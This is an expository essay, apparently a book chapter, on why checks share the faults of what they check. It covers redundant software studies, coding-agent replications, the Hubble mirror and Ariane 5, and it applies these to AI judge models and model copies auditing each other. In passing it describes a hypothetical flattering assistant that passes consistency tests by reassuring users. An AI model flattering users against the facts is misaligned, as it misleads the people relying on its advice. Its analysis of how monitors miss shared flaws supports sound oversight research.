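A tester who does not know the sine of 1 can still check a sine program by running it on 1 and π − 1, which have the same sine. If the program wrongly treats its input as degrees, it returns about 0.017 for 1 and 0.037 for π − 1, so the tester knows it has a fault.

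However, a program that returns half the true sine passes, since halving both sides leaves them equal. So does a program that returns 0 for every angle. Adding another relation can catch both errors. For any angle *x*, the square of sin(*x*) plus the square of sin(*x* + π/2) equals 1, and both faulty programs violate this. This relation is stronger because the 1 is a fixed number that does not come from the program.

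A program that computes sin(5*x*) satisfies both relations. It also returns the correct value of 1 at π/2, so using only that anchor would miss the error, although an anchor at π/4 would reveal it. One anchor was enough for the linear program because a theorem had already narrowed the possibilities to functions with a single unknown multiplier. Many more wrong functions satisfy the two sine relations, so the tester needs more facts from outside.

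### Units that test one another

If a program cannot be trusted to test itself, several units might test each other. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, some of a computer's *n* units test others and report "faulty" or "not faulty". A sound unit always reports correctly, but a faulty one may report either result, whatever the state of the unit it tested. An engineer must identify every faulty unit from these reports, knowing only that there are at most *t* of them.

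They prove that some arrangement of tests makes this possible if *n* is at least 2*t* + 1, and that none does if *n* is smaller. To see why four units are too few for two faults, let A and B be sound and C and D faulty. A and B clear each other and report C and D as faulty. C and D may also clear each other and report A and B as faulty. The reports are then symmetrical, so the engineer cannot tell which pair is sound.

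A fifth unit breaks the tie. Suppose every unit tests every other, and A, B and E all clear one another. If one of them were sound and another faulty, the sound one would have reported the fault, so the three are either all sound or all faulty. At most two units can be faulty, so all three are sound, and the engineer can trust their reports, which identify C and D as faulty.

Suppose the limit was wrong and three of the five units are faulty. They may report one another as sound and the two sound units as faulty, which would lead the engineer to misdiagnose all five. The engineer could not detect this error from the reports. Preparata and colleagues note that when units test each other around a ring and every report is "not faulty", either no unit is faulty or all of them are.

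The limit *t* has to come from outside the system, for instance from records of how often such parts break. Those records work for parts that wear out separately, but a shared design flaw can make every unit faulty at once, which exceeds the limit. Later work relaxed parts of the model but kept assumptions of this kind. Thulasiraman and Su write in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* that most algorithms based on the model assume a single, highly reliable supervisor that analyses the reports. Another version compares the outputs of pairs of units instead of having them test each other. It assumes that a sound unit and a faulty one always disagree, but two faulty units may agree, so agreement alone does not show that either is sound.

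Five copies of the same language model are like the ring. If they have identical weights, a fault in the objective affects all of them or none, so we would expect unanimous approval either way. Adding a sixth copy might help with random slips, but it wouldn't help detect a fault in the objective.

### Testing whether value judgements are consistent

For each of these guarantees, someone could define a correct answer before the check began. For example, *C* is correct if it equals *AB*, whatever the program returns. The check also had to differ from the computation, either by using different arithmetic or by making random choices that the program could not predict. The guarantees also relied on outside facts, such as *f*(1) = 2 or the limit on faulty units.

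Tests of a model's value judgements often have only part of this. A tester might ask a model which of two replies to a user is better, then swap their order, reword the question, or add a third reply to check whether the preferences are circular. If the model prefers whichever reply comes first, its two verdicts conflict, and at least one of them is wrong. Repeating the same question measures how much the verdicts vary by chance. These tests find real faults with little effort.

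But if a model gives every reply a score and always prefers the higher one, its preferences never run in a circle and don't depend on the order of the replies. This is true for any scoring rule, including one that rewards flattery, just as every multiplier passes the linearity test. Asking the model many times and taking the majority verdict, like the repair procedure for linear functions, removes stray errors but leaves the model's usual standard in place, whether or not that standard is right.

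An anchor helps here too, but one is far from enough, because a scoring rule could in principle assign a separate score to every possible reply, whereas a linear function has only one unknown multiplier. Two questions were enough for the robot on the island only because the tester assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of three colours. Nobody has a comparable theorem for language models' value judgements.

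Statistical testing is a weaker substitute for proof. If people judge 300 cases drawn at random from some pool and the model agrees with them every time, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees with them on less than about 1% of the pool. This holds only if the people judge well and the model behaves the same outside the test, and it does not extend to cases unlike those in the pool.

The choice of relation also matters, because a good one can expose some faults that look coherent from the model's side. The makers of the pleasing assistant reworded the question about the retirement plan but did not vary what the user hoped to hear. An honest adviser's verdict on the sums shouldn't depend on that hope, so the makers could send the same plan twice, once from a user who is relieved to have the matter settled and once from a user who suspects a mistake. The assistant would approve the plan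 for the first user and find the double-counted pension for the second.

Its makers had to know that honest advice has this property, just as the tester of the sine program had to know some trigonometry. An assistant that reassured every user, including the suspicious ones, would pass this test for the same reason that a sine program that always returns 0 passes the comparison of *x* with π − *x*. Someone would have to add up the pensions to catch that assistant.

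## Redundant software: how often independent versions fail together

A second opinion, whether it comes from a person, a program or another model, helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Since the 1980s, software engineers have measured how often independent versions of a program fail together. They studied ordinary programs rather than values, but they could count the failures because they knew the right answers, which auditors of AI systems rarely do.

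Their work grew out of N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions then run on every input, and a voter selects the majority output. Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle is the same idea with two versions and no vote.

If the versions fail independently, voting is extremely effective. Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. The vote fails when at least two of them do, which happens on a fraction

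3*p*² − 2*p*³

of inputs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the example of versions that each fail once in a million runs. Three of them together would fail about three times in a trillion. But multiplying the probabilities like this is only valid if the failure of one version makes the failure of another no more likely.

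### Some cases are hard for everyone

Separate teams do not guarantee separate failures, for a reason that Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put in mathematical form. They imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on *x*. Now pick two of these programs at random. On any one input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail there is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

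E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how unevenly the difficulty is spread. The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, two programmers who have never met will write programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

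Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a builder and a checker. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw when handling case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses a flaw there. The share of cases in which a flaw gets past both is

E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the builder and the checker tend to struggle with the same cases. To see how large its effect can be, take 1,000 jobs, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard:

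| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the builder introduces a flaw | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Chance that the checker misses a flaw | 5% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Flaws introduced | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Flaws that escape | 0.9 | 45 | 45.9 |

Flaws escape in 4.6% of jobs, five times the roughly 0.9% expected from multiplying the averages, 6.8% and 13.5%. Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio, ρ. It is 1 if the two fail independently and more than 1 if they tend to fail together.

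A second way to calculate ρ shows how a tester could overrate the checker. The checker misses 67.5% of the 68 flaws that the builder introduces. If a tester instead planted flaws evenly across all the jobs, the checker would miss only 13.5% of them. Dividing 67.5% by 13.5% gives ρ = 5 again. The tester would conclude that the checker catches six flaws in seven, when it catches only one in three of the builder's flaws.

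Before the check, 6.8% of the jobs contain a flaw. If the checker raises no false alarms, 4.7% of the jobs it passes still contain one. An independent checker with the same average would have reduced this to 1%.

If both averages stay the same but the tenth of jobs in which the checker misses 90% of flaws are now ones the builder finds easy, flaws escape in only 0.5% of jobs. ρ is then about 0.56, which is better than independence. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the earlier model to cover this possibility by letting teams use different methods, so that they may find different inputs difficult. When a project requires its teams to work differently, engineers call this forced diversity.

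*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with nuclear reactor shutdown programs in which some pairs of faults never caused failures at the same time. One program's faulty function could err only by returning 1, and its counterpart in the other program could err only by returning 0, so the two were never wrong together.

### Why adding checkers stops helping

People often respond to an unreliable checker by adding more checkers. Suppose each one misses 10% of flaws, and an alarm from any of them is enough to catch a flaw. If they fail independently, three checkers together miss only 0.1% of flaws.

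Suppose instead that a fifth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a misunderstanding common to all of them. Then 2% of flaws get past every checker, however many there are. Each checker misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and these misses do become rare in combination:

| Number of checkers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
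|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The second checker is well worth having, but the third adds little. After that, the only way to improve much is to reduce the failures the checkers share. Assuming that they fail independently would underestimate the miss rate of five checkers by a factor of about 2,000.

A majority vote can even make failure more likely. If an input is so confusing that 60% of programmers would get it wrong, a single version fails on it with a probability of 60%, a vote among three versions with 65%, and a vote among five with 68%. As the number of versions grows, the vote settles on the answer most programmers would give. Voting helps on inputs that most versions get right, which for many programs means nearly all inputs. But if the error is systematic, such as a habit of flattery that most of the voters share,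 adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers were already relying on separately written programs to fail independently when Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Some engineers had also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct, which would have avoided the work of determining the right answers.

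Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and evaluates 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and received 15 worked examples for debugging.

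Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The experimenters used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Next they ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

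Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used the observed failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ to work out *P*₀, the chance that no version fails on a given input, and *P*₁, the chance that exactly one does. What remains is the chance that two or more fail:

*P*more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

With these failure rates, independence predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number, *K*, was 1,255. The test statistic expresses the gap in standard deviations, with *n* standing for the million inputs:

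*z* = (*K* − *nP*more) ÷ √(*nP*more(1 − *P*more))

The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

Every common fault found in the first analysis affected programs from both universities, so the shared faults did not come from one group of students who had learned the same bad habits. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision. The programs also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer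 forgot about 180. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Even so, voting reduced failures considerably. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a voting group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. A calculation that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

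### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected these findings. Knight and Leveson quote and answer each of their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly objected that N-version programming is a rigorous development process and the experiment had tested a casual one, in which students worked alone on a small problem and their programs had to pass only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that a proper process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

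He also pointed to his own group's experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that voting depends on whether versions fail on the same inputs, so counting identical faults is the wrong measure. Versions with quite different faults can still fail together. In their own experiment, some coincident failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs. They also said that Avizienis's group had not published any test of whether failures were independent. In a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to his, failures were again not independent.

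They also argued that the more rigorous process had made the programs less diverse. Their own specification described only what the program had to do, while the 64-page flight-control specification prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results, so the teams had little room to differ. They answered the charge of poor quality by pointing out that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates had been published.

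Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, they disagree, and the system at least detects that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when one is needed, since otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by always refusing to answer. That is right for an interceptor that has to launch or not, but Joseph's objection has more force for testing than for flight control. When a second program is used only as a check, any disagreement is useful because it gives the tester a reason to investigate.

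Bishop's review of the later experiments supports parts of both positions. In the NASA study, an average group of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version. In a flight-control experiment with a stricter development process and more thorough acceptance tests, the improvement was about 13-fold, and the programs shared fewer faults. Careful development therefore reduces coincident failures, but none of these results supports the independence formula.

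Bishop also argues that the interceptor task may exaggerate the problem because its specification contains many "or" operations, each of which gives "true" if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error shows only when all the others are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, so even unrelated errors in two versions tend to show on the same inputs. If all the other conditions are false on one input in a hundred, this effect alone makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as independence predicts. Bishop therefore suggests that the task could be close to a worst case.

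Butler and Finelli show that engineers cannot test whether a system's versions fail independently when the system must be extremely reliable. For a three-version system to fail less than once in a billion runs, any two of its versions must fail together less than once in a billion runs. Demonstrating this takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability of the whole system directly. They estimate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure.

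### Checks inside the program

Voting compares finished outputs, but programmers can also write checks that examine a program's intermediate results while it runs. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) compared the two methods on the interceptor task. Each of 24 programmers first wrote checks using only the specification, then received an existing version of the program and added more checks with access to its code.

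The programmers varied greatly in how well their checks detected faults. Checks written from the specification alone caught less than those checks combined with ones written from the code. Some checks were in the wrong place and missed faults they might otherwise have caught. Others reported errors that did not exist, and the added code introduced new faults into the programs.

But the checks also exposed faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed over a million inputs. They caught these faults because they examined values inside the program, whereas the vote compared only final results, which can be correct by luck. A voting system could compare internal values too, but then all the versions would have to compute the same values in the same order, which would defeat the purpose of writing several. Overall, though, voting found no fewer faults. Bishop reports that comparing the interceptor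 programs with one another revealed 18 of 27 faults, as many as the more laborious methods found.

These results are encouraging for checks of a system's internals, but the programmers knew from the specification what each intermediate value was supposed to be. From the code alone, they could have checked only that it was consistent with itself. Incorrect code can pass such a check, as the program that computed 3*x* instead of 2*x* passed every test of linearity.

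### Coding agents in place of students

Writing 27 versions of a program used to require 27 programmers, but coding agents can now do it at little cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with such agents, using the original specification.

They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Among the other 21, twelve did not deliver the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs, with a new reference program in Python as the oracle. The results can be set beside those of 1986:

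| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a voting group of three | about 40 | 131 |

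The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, which is 29 standard deviations above the expected number. Using a different programming language hardly helped. Each of the three languages had 419 inputs on which at least two versions failed. There were only 429 such inputs overall, so they must be almost the same inputs in each language. Changing the agent system did not reliably help either. Ron and colleagues could compare the failure patterns of 158 pairs of versions from different systems, and 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

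Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius were 6, a program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

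Here the specification was clear and the problem was just hard. Ron and colleagues found a real ambiguity in two other conditions. The specification does not define how to measure an angle, and two mathematically equivalent methods can disagree in borderline cases, as happened with the students' cosines. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification.

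Ron and colleagues consider the experiment strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. No failures occurred in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of single versions.

Voting reduced failures largely by outvoting one bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, single versions would average about 173 failures. Voting did much less against the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs each, nearly the full set of 419. Voting reduced the agents' failures only about threefold, compared with about 17-fold for the students. The agents' single versions failed less often than the students', but the agents' voting groups failed more often. These rates are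 not strictly comparable because the two experiments used different test inputs and different reference programs.

### Many models and many problems

The interceptor program is a single task, and perhaps an unusually difficult one for voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then examined where the rest failed.

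If one solution fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, independence predicts that they will share

*F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T*

failures on average. Two solutions that each fail three tests out of ten should therefore have about 0.9 failures in common. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%.

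Voting raised the pass rate only slightly. A single solution passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, a vote among three solutions 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have helped if the solutions had failed independently. The actual gain was 43% of that for three solutions and 44% for five.

Part of this shortfall arises because the study's definition of independence treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that solutions will fail together more often than this baseline predicts, even if their authors share nothing but the problem. Comparing groups within the study is a better way to measure the effect of a shared author. Voting achieved 44% of the possible gain in groups of three that mixed different models, but only 27% in groups where one model had written all three solutions. Changing the prompt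 made almost no difference, so rewording it is a poor substitute for using a different model.

The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped relatively little, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three. But the most reliable pairing of models still passed slightly less often than the best single model, at 97% against 98%. The twelve models did not include the largest available, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. Later experiments with judge models test whether stronger models make more similar mistakes.

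Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, even though most of them had the same underlying fault. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid instead of examining how the values were arranged. Knight and Leveson had seen the reverse, with different faults causing the same failures. Because one fault can also cause different failures, a low rate of coincident failure does not prove that two programs are based on different reasoning.

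### Where the right answers came from

All of these failure counts depend on an oracle. Knight and Leveson used the gold program, and Ron and colleagues used a reference program that they had checked with its own set of 82 tests. Nogueira and colleagues used solutions written by people, and dropped six problems that allowed more than one valid output because correctness would have been hard to judge. The coincident-failure ratio also needs an oracle, since calculating how many flaws a checker misses requires knowing where the flaws are.

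An oracle can also be wrong. When researchers repeated the reactor experiment that Bishop describes, they found a fault common to the original programs, which everyone had regarded as perfect. The fault had survived because the acceptance test was incorrect. Bishop warns more generally that several versions may achieve "high conformity to the wrong specification".

We have no gold program for a language model's values, so nobody can draw up the corresponding table of failures. Ghanem argues that models of similar origin will miss one another's flaws when they build, defend and test software, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles. In software, a tester can at least plant flaws and count them. Without an oracle to supply the correct answers, mistakes show up only when versions disagree, so a mistake that all the versions share goes undetected.

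## Accident reports: the Hubble mirror and Ariane 5

When a product and its checks share a mistake, engineers often discover it only after the product is in use. Official inquiries have reconstructed two such failures in detail. Engineers used the same faulty instrument to guide the polishing of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror and to approve the result. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, the main and backup guidance units both failed because they ran the same program.

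### How Hubble's mirror got the wrong shape

NASA launched Hubble in April 1990 and announced two months later that the telescope could not focus properly. A board led by Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to the main mirror and published its findings in *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990).

The mirror is a glass disc 2.4 metres across, and the Perkin-Elmer Corporation finished polishing it in 1981. To shape such a mirror, opticians reflect light off the surface, work out where the shape is wrong, polish away a little glass there and test again. This is easy if the mirror should be part of a sphere, but Hubble's needed a slightly different curve. The opticians therefore viewed it through a null corrector, a device that makes a mirror with the intended curve look spherical. The light then forms stripes, which are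 straight if the mirror matches the corrector and bent otherwise.

Perkin-Elmer designed a new corrector for the job, the reflective null corrector, with two small mirrors and a lens. It is accurate only if the distances between these parts are correct to within a hundredth of a millimetre. To position the lens, a technician aimed a beam of light at the polished end of a metal rod of known length. A cap on the rod had a small hole to centre the beam and a dull coating to stop the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken off beside the hole. The technician apparently focused the beam on the bare patch instead of the end of the rod, which left the lens 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror.

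The board measured that distance directly but had to infer the cause because the records were missing. When investigators tried the procedure with the original equipment, they found the mistake easy to make. There had also been a warning at the time, when the lens's adjusting screws could not reach the position that the rod seemed to require. Someone added spacers to make room, and nobody measured the distance again.

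The opticians then polished the mirror until the corrector showed nearly straight stripes. They measured any remaining error as the average distortion of the reflected light, in wavelengths of the test laser. In the final test in February 1982, the corrector showed an error of less than 0.014 wavelengths, which was better than the contract required. The true error was about 0.4 wavelengths, ten times the tolerance and nearly 30 times what the test had shown. According to CBS News, the mirror was too shallow towards its edge by up to 2 microns. That was enough to spread 70% of a star's light over a circle seven times as wide as the specification allowed.

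The final test could not have revealed this error. The opticians had polished the mirror until it matched the corrector, so any error in the corrector became part of the mirror, and the mirror would have passed wherever the lens was. The test would have exposed uneven polishing, and in that respect the mirror was excellent.

### Two instruments that showed the error

Two other instruments at Perkin-Elmer exposed the mistake. Opticians used the refractive null corrector, an older kind of corrector made only of lenses, for the early polishing and again in May 1981 to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre. The inverse null corrector simulated a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective corrector before and after each series of tests to check the alignment. It should have produced straight stripes, but they were bent every time.

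NASA's board later worked out how accurate these instruments had been:

| Instrument | Main use | Actual accuracy, in wavelengths | Error it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective corrector | Final polishing and final test | Wrong by about 0.4 | Less than 0.014 in the mirror |
| Refractive corrector | Early polishing and central curvature | Within 0.02 | About 0.4 in the mirror |
| Inverse corrector | Alignment of the reflective corrector | Within 0.14 | About 0.4 in the reflective corrector |

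With only two instruments, the engineers could not have told which was wrong, but with three they could have judged which was more likely at fault. If the reflective corrector was right, the other two had to be wrong by a similar amount even though they were built differently, whereas a single fault in the reflective corrector explained both readings.

Nobody made this comparison, partly because nobody calculated the size of either error. The technicians used the inverse corrector's stripes only as a rough guide to alignment. The procedure for the curvature test was to look only at the stripes near the centre of the mirror. The 0.4 in the refractive corrector's row comes from a 1990 computer analysis of the old photographs.

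Perkin-Elmer also discounted the two instruments because its engineers had concluded that only the reflective corrector could measure to the required 0.01 wavelengths. They called it "certified" and the others "uncertified", though they never defined the terms and the board found no record of any certification. They blamed the inverse corrector's bent stripes on faulty spacing inside that instrument. The board did find a mistake in the instrument's design, but it was much too small to account for the stripes.

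The engineers held the refractive corrector's results to the standard for certifying a mirror, although those results could have revealed a fault without meeting it. A tape measure can show that a steel shaft is ten centimetres too long, even though it can't confirm the shaft's length to a hundredth of a millimetre. The corrector may not have been accurate enough to certify the mirror, but it was 20 times more accurate than it needed to be to detect an error of 0.4 wavelengths.

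Rodney's companion report from NASA's safety office, *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, cites outside optical consultants who reached a similar view. They thought the reflective corrector was the logical choice if Perkin-Elmer used only one, but found that checking it against the refractive corrector would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore".

Members of the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned about the readings and told their division manager, but the matter went no further. The designers of the corrector did not keep track of how the division was using it. Quality inspectors were not optics experts and could not enter the area where technicians assembled the instruments. The written procedures mostly did not state the expected results, so inexperienced staff could not recognise a bad one. The project was also over budget and behind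 schedule, and NASA's managers were dealing with a threat of cancellation. Rodney notes that no one filed a formal report of the anomalies, which would have brought them to the attention of senior people.

Better evidence was also available. NASA had paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror using different instruments. The board believed this mirror had the correct shape, and either the mirror or Kodak's instruments could have served as a cross-check. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for gross errors, but managers did not seriously consider them. A full test of the assembled telescope at the specified accuracy would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly, but a much cruder test would have caught this error.

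Perkin-Elmer had independent evidence but overruled it in favour of the instrument used to shape the mirror. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI gave good test results more weight than expert testers' unease about GPT-4o.

The faulty corrector had stood untouched since the final test, so it was useful evidence once engineers knew about the fault. *Hubble Space Telescope optics* (Burrows, 1991) reports that measurements of the corrector agreed with the analysis of images from orbit, which let designers work out the necessary correction with confidence. Astronauts fitted the corrective optics in December 1993 (NASA, *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*).

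### Ariane 5: the backup fails first

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other stood by, and the main computer was to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The failure developed as follows:

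1. Both units were still running a routine that aligns them before lift-off. It has no purpose once the rocket is moving.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, and the program had no protection against this.
3. The backup unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required, 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command.
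4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern describing its failure. The main computer read this as flight data.
6. On the basis of those numbers, the computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, its boosters tore away, and it destroyed itself as designed.

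Each unit's self-check detected a real error in its own program, but the specified response, shutting the unit down, was the problem. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributes that response to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out in one unit, an identical unit is probably still sound, so it makes sense to stop the damaged one and switch over. Software does not wear out; a design error is present in every copy from the start, and two copies that receive the same data will hit the same error at almost the same moment. The shutdown rule therefore disabled what the board calls "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

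Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) explains that spacecraft with three or four voting computers can also fail this way if all the computers run the same software.

### What Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4

The alignment routine ran during flight because of a requirement from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. An Ariane 4 countdown might stop in the last few seconds, and fully realigning the units would take 45 minutes or more. Keeping the routine running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode let the team restart the countdown quickly. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

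The missing protection also made sense for Ariane 4. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected only four, to keep the unit's computer within its limit of 80% of capacity. They reasoned that the other three either were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4 for the variable that caused the failure, but Ariane 5's horizontal speed built up five times as fast.

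A good flight record on Ariane 4 was therefore little evidence about Ariane 5, since no Ariane 4 flight had produced a number that large. The supplier never tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Simulations of the whole flight did include the trajectory, but they used software models in place of the real units. The project team had planned to use the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly on the grounds that the units should already have passed their own tests.

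The supplier had built a unit that met its specification (verification), but nobody had checked whether the specification suited the new rocket (validation). After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software with the actual trajectory. A similar ground test before launch would have exposed the problem.

### A shared instrument and a shared program

Perkin-Elmer's opticians removed the errors that the corrector showed them but left the error it had introduced. The same can happen when a developer trains a model on a judge model's scores and then evaluates it with the same kind of judge. Training steers the model toward whatever the judge approves, even where the judge is wrong, so the model will probably score well whether or not the judge's standard is right. The parallel is inexact because the corrector had a single fixed error that investigators could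 measure, while a judge model's errors may differ from case to case.

Ariane's backup is more like a second copy of a model that takes over from the first or audits it. A copy helps with a random fault, but with a design fault the chance that both fail is the same as the chance that one fails, so a third identical unit would not have saved the rocket. Failing together every time is the extreme case of the coincident failures that Eckhardt and Lee described.

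The two accidents also called for different remedies. Perkin-Elmer already had the evidence it needed, and someone with the right knowledge only had to look at it. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such evidence and would have needed a new test to produce it. A second team writing separate software might have protected the conversion, but it might equally have made the same assumption if it worked from the same specification. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* therefore recommends that dissimilar backup software start from different requirements and be verified separately.

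### Failures without a denominator

Inquiries can establish how an accident happened, but not how often such accidents happen. Nobody convenes a board when engineers dismiss a reading from a poor instrument and turn out to be right, so engineers can't learn from the Hubble case how much weight they should usually give an instrument that disagrees with others. Allen's board also acknowledged that its judgements benefited from hindsight. The Ariane inquiry doesn't count the flights on which an identical backup took over from a broken unit and saved the mission.

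Collecting more accidents does not solve this. Prokop analyses 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace, including Ariane 5. In 85% of them the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it stopped. Prokop suggests that many of the incidents, perhaps all, could count as common-mode failures, but did not study this.

The collection contains every incident that two NASA teams could find with credible documentation. It doesn't include the flights on which similar software worked, so the 55 incidents could have come from a thousand flights or a hundred thousand. The 85% may also misrepresent software errors in general, because a computer that stops and restarts without harm is less likely to leave a published record than a lost spacecraft.

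## Experiments with judge models where the right answer is known

Unlike accident reports, experiments can give the total number of cases, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Researchers give language models thousands of exam questions, have a judge model mark the answers without seeing the answer key, and then use the key to count how many wrong answers the judge passed.

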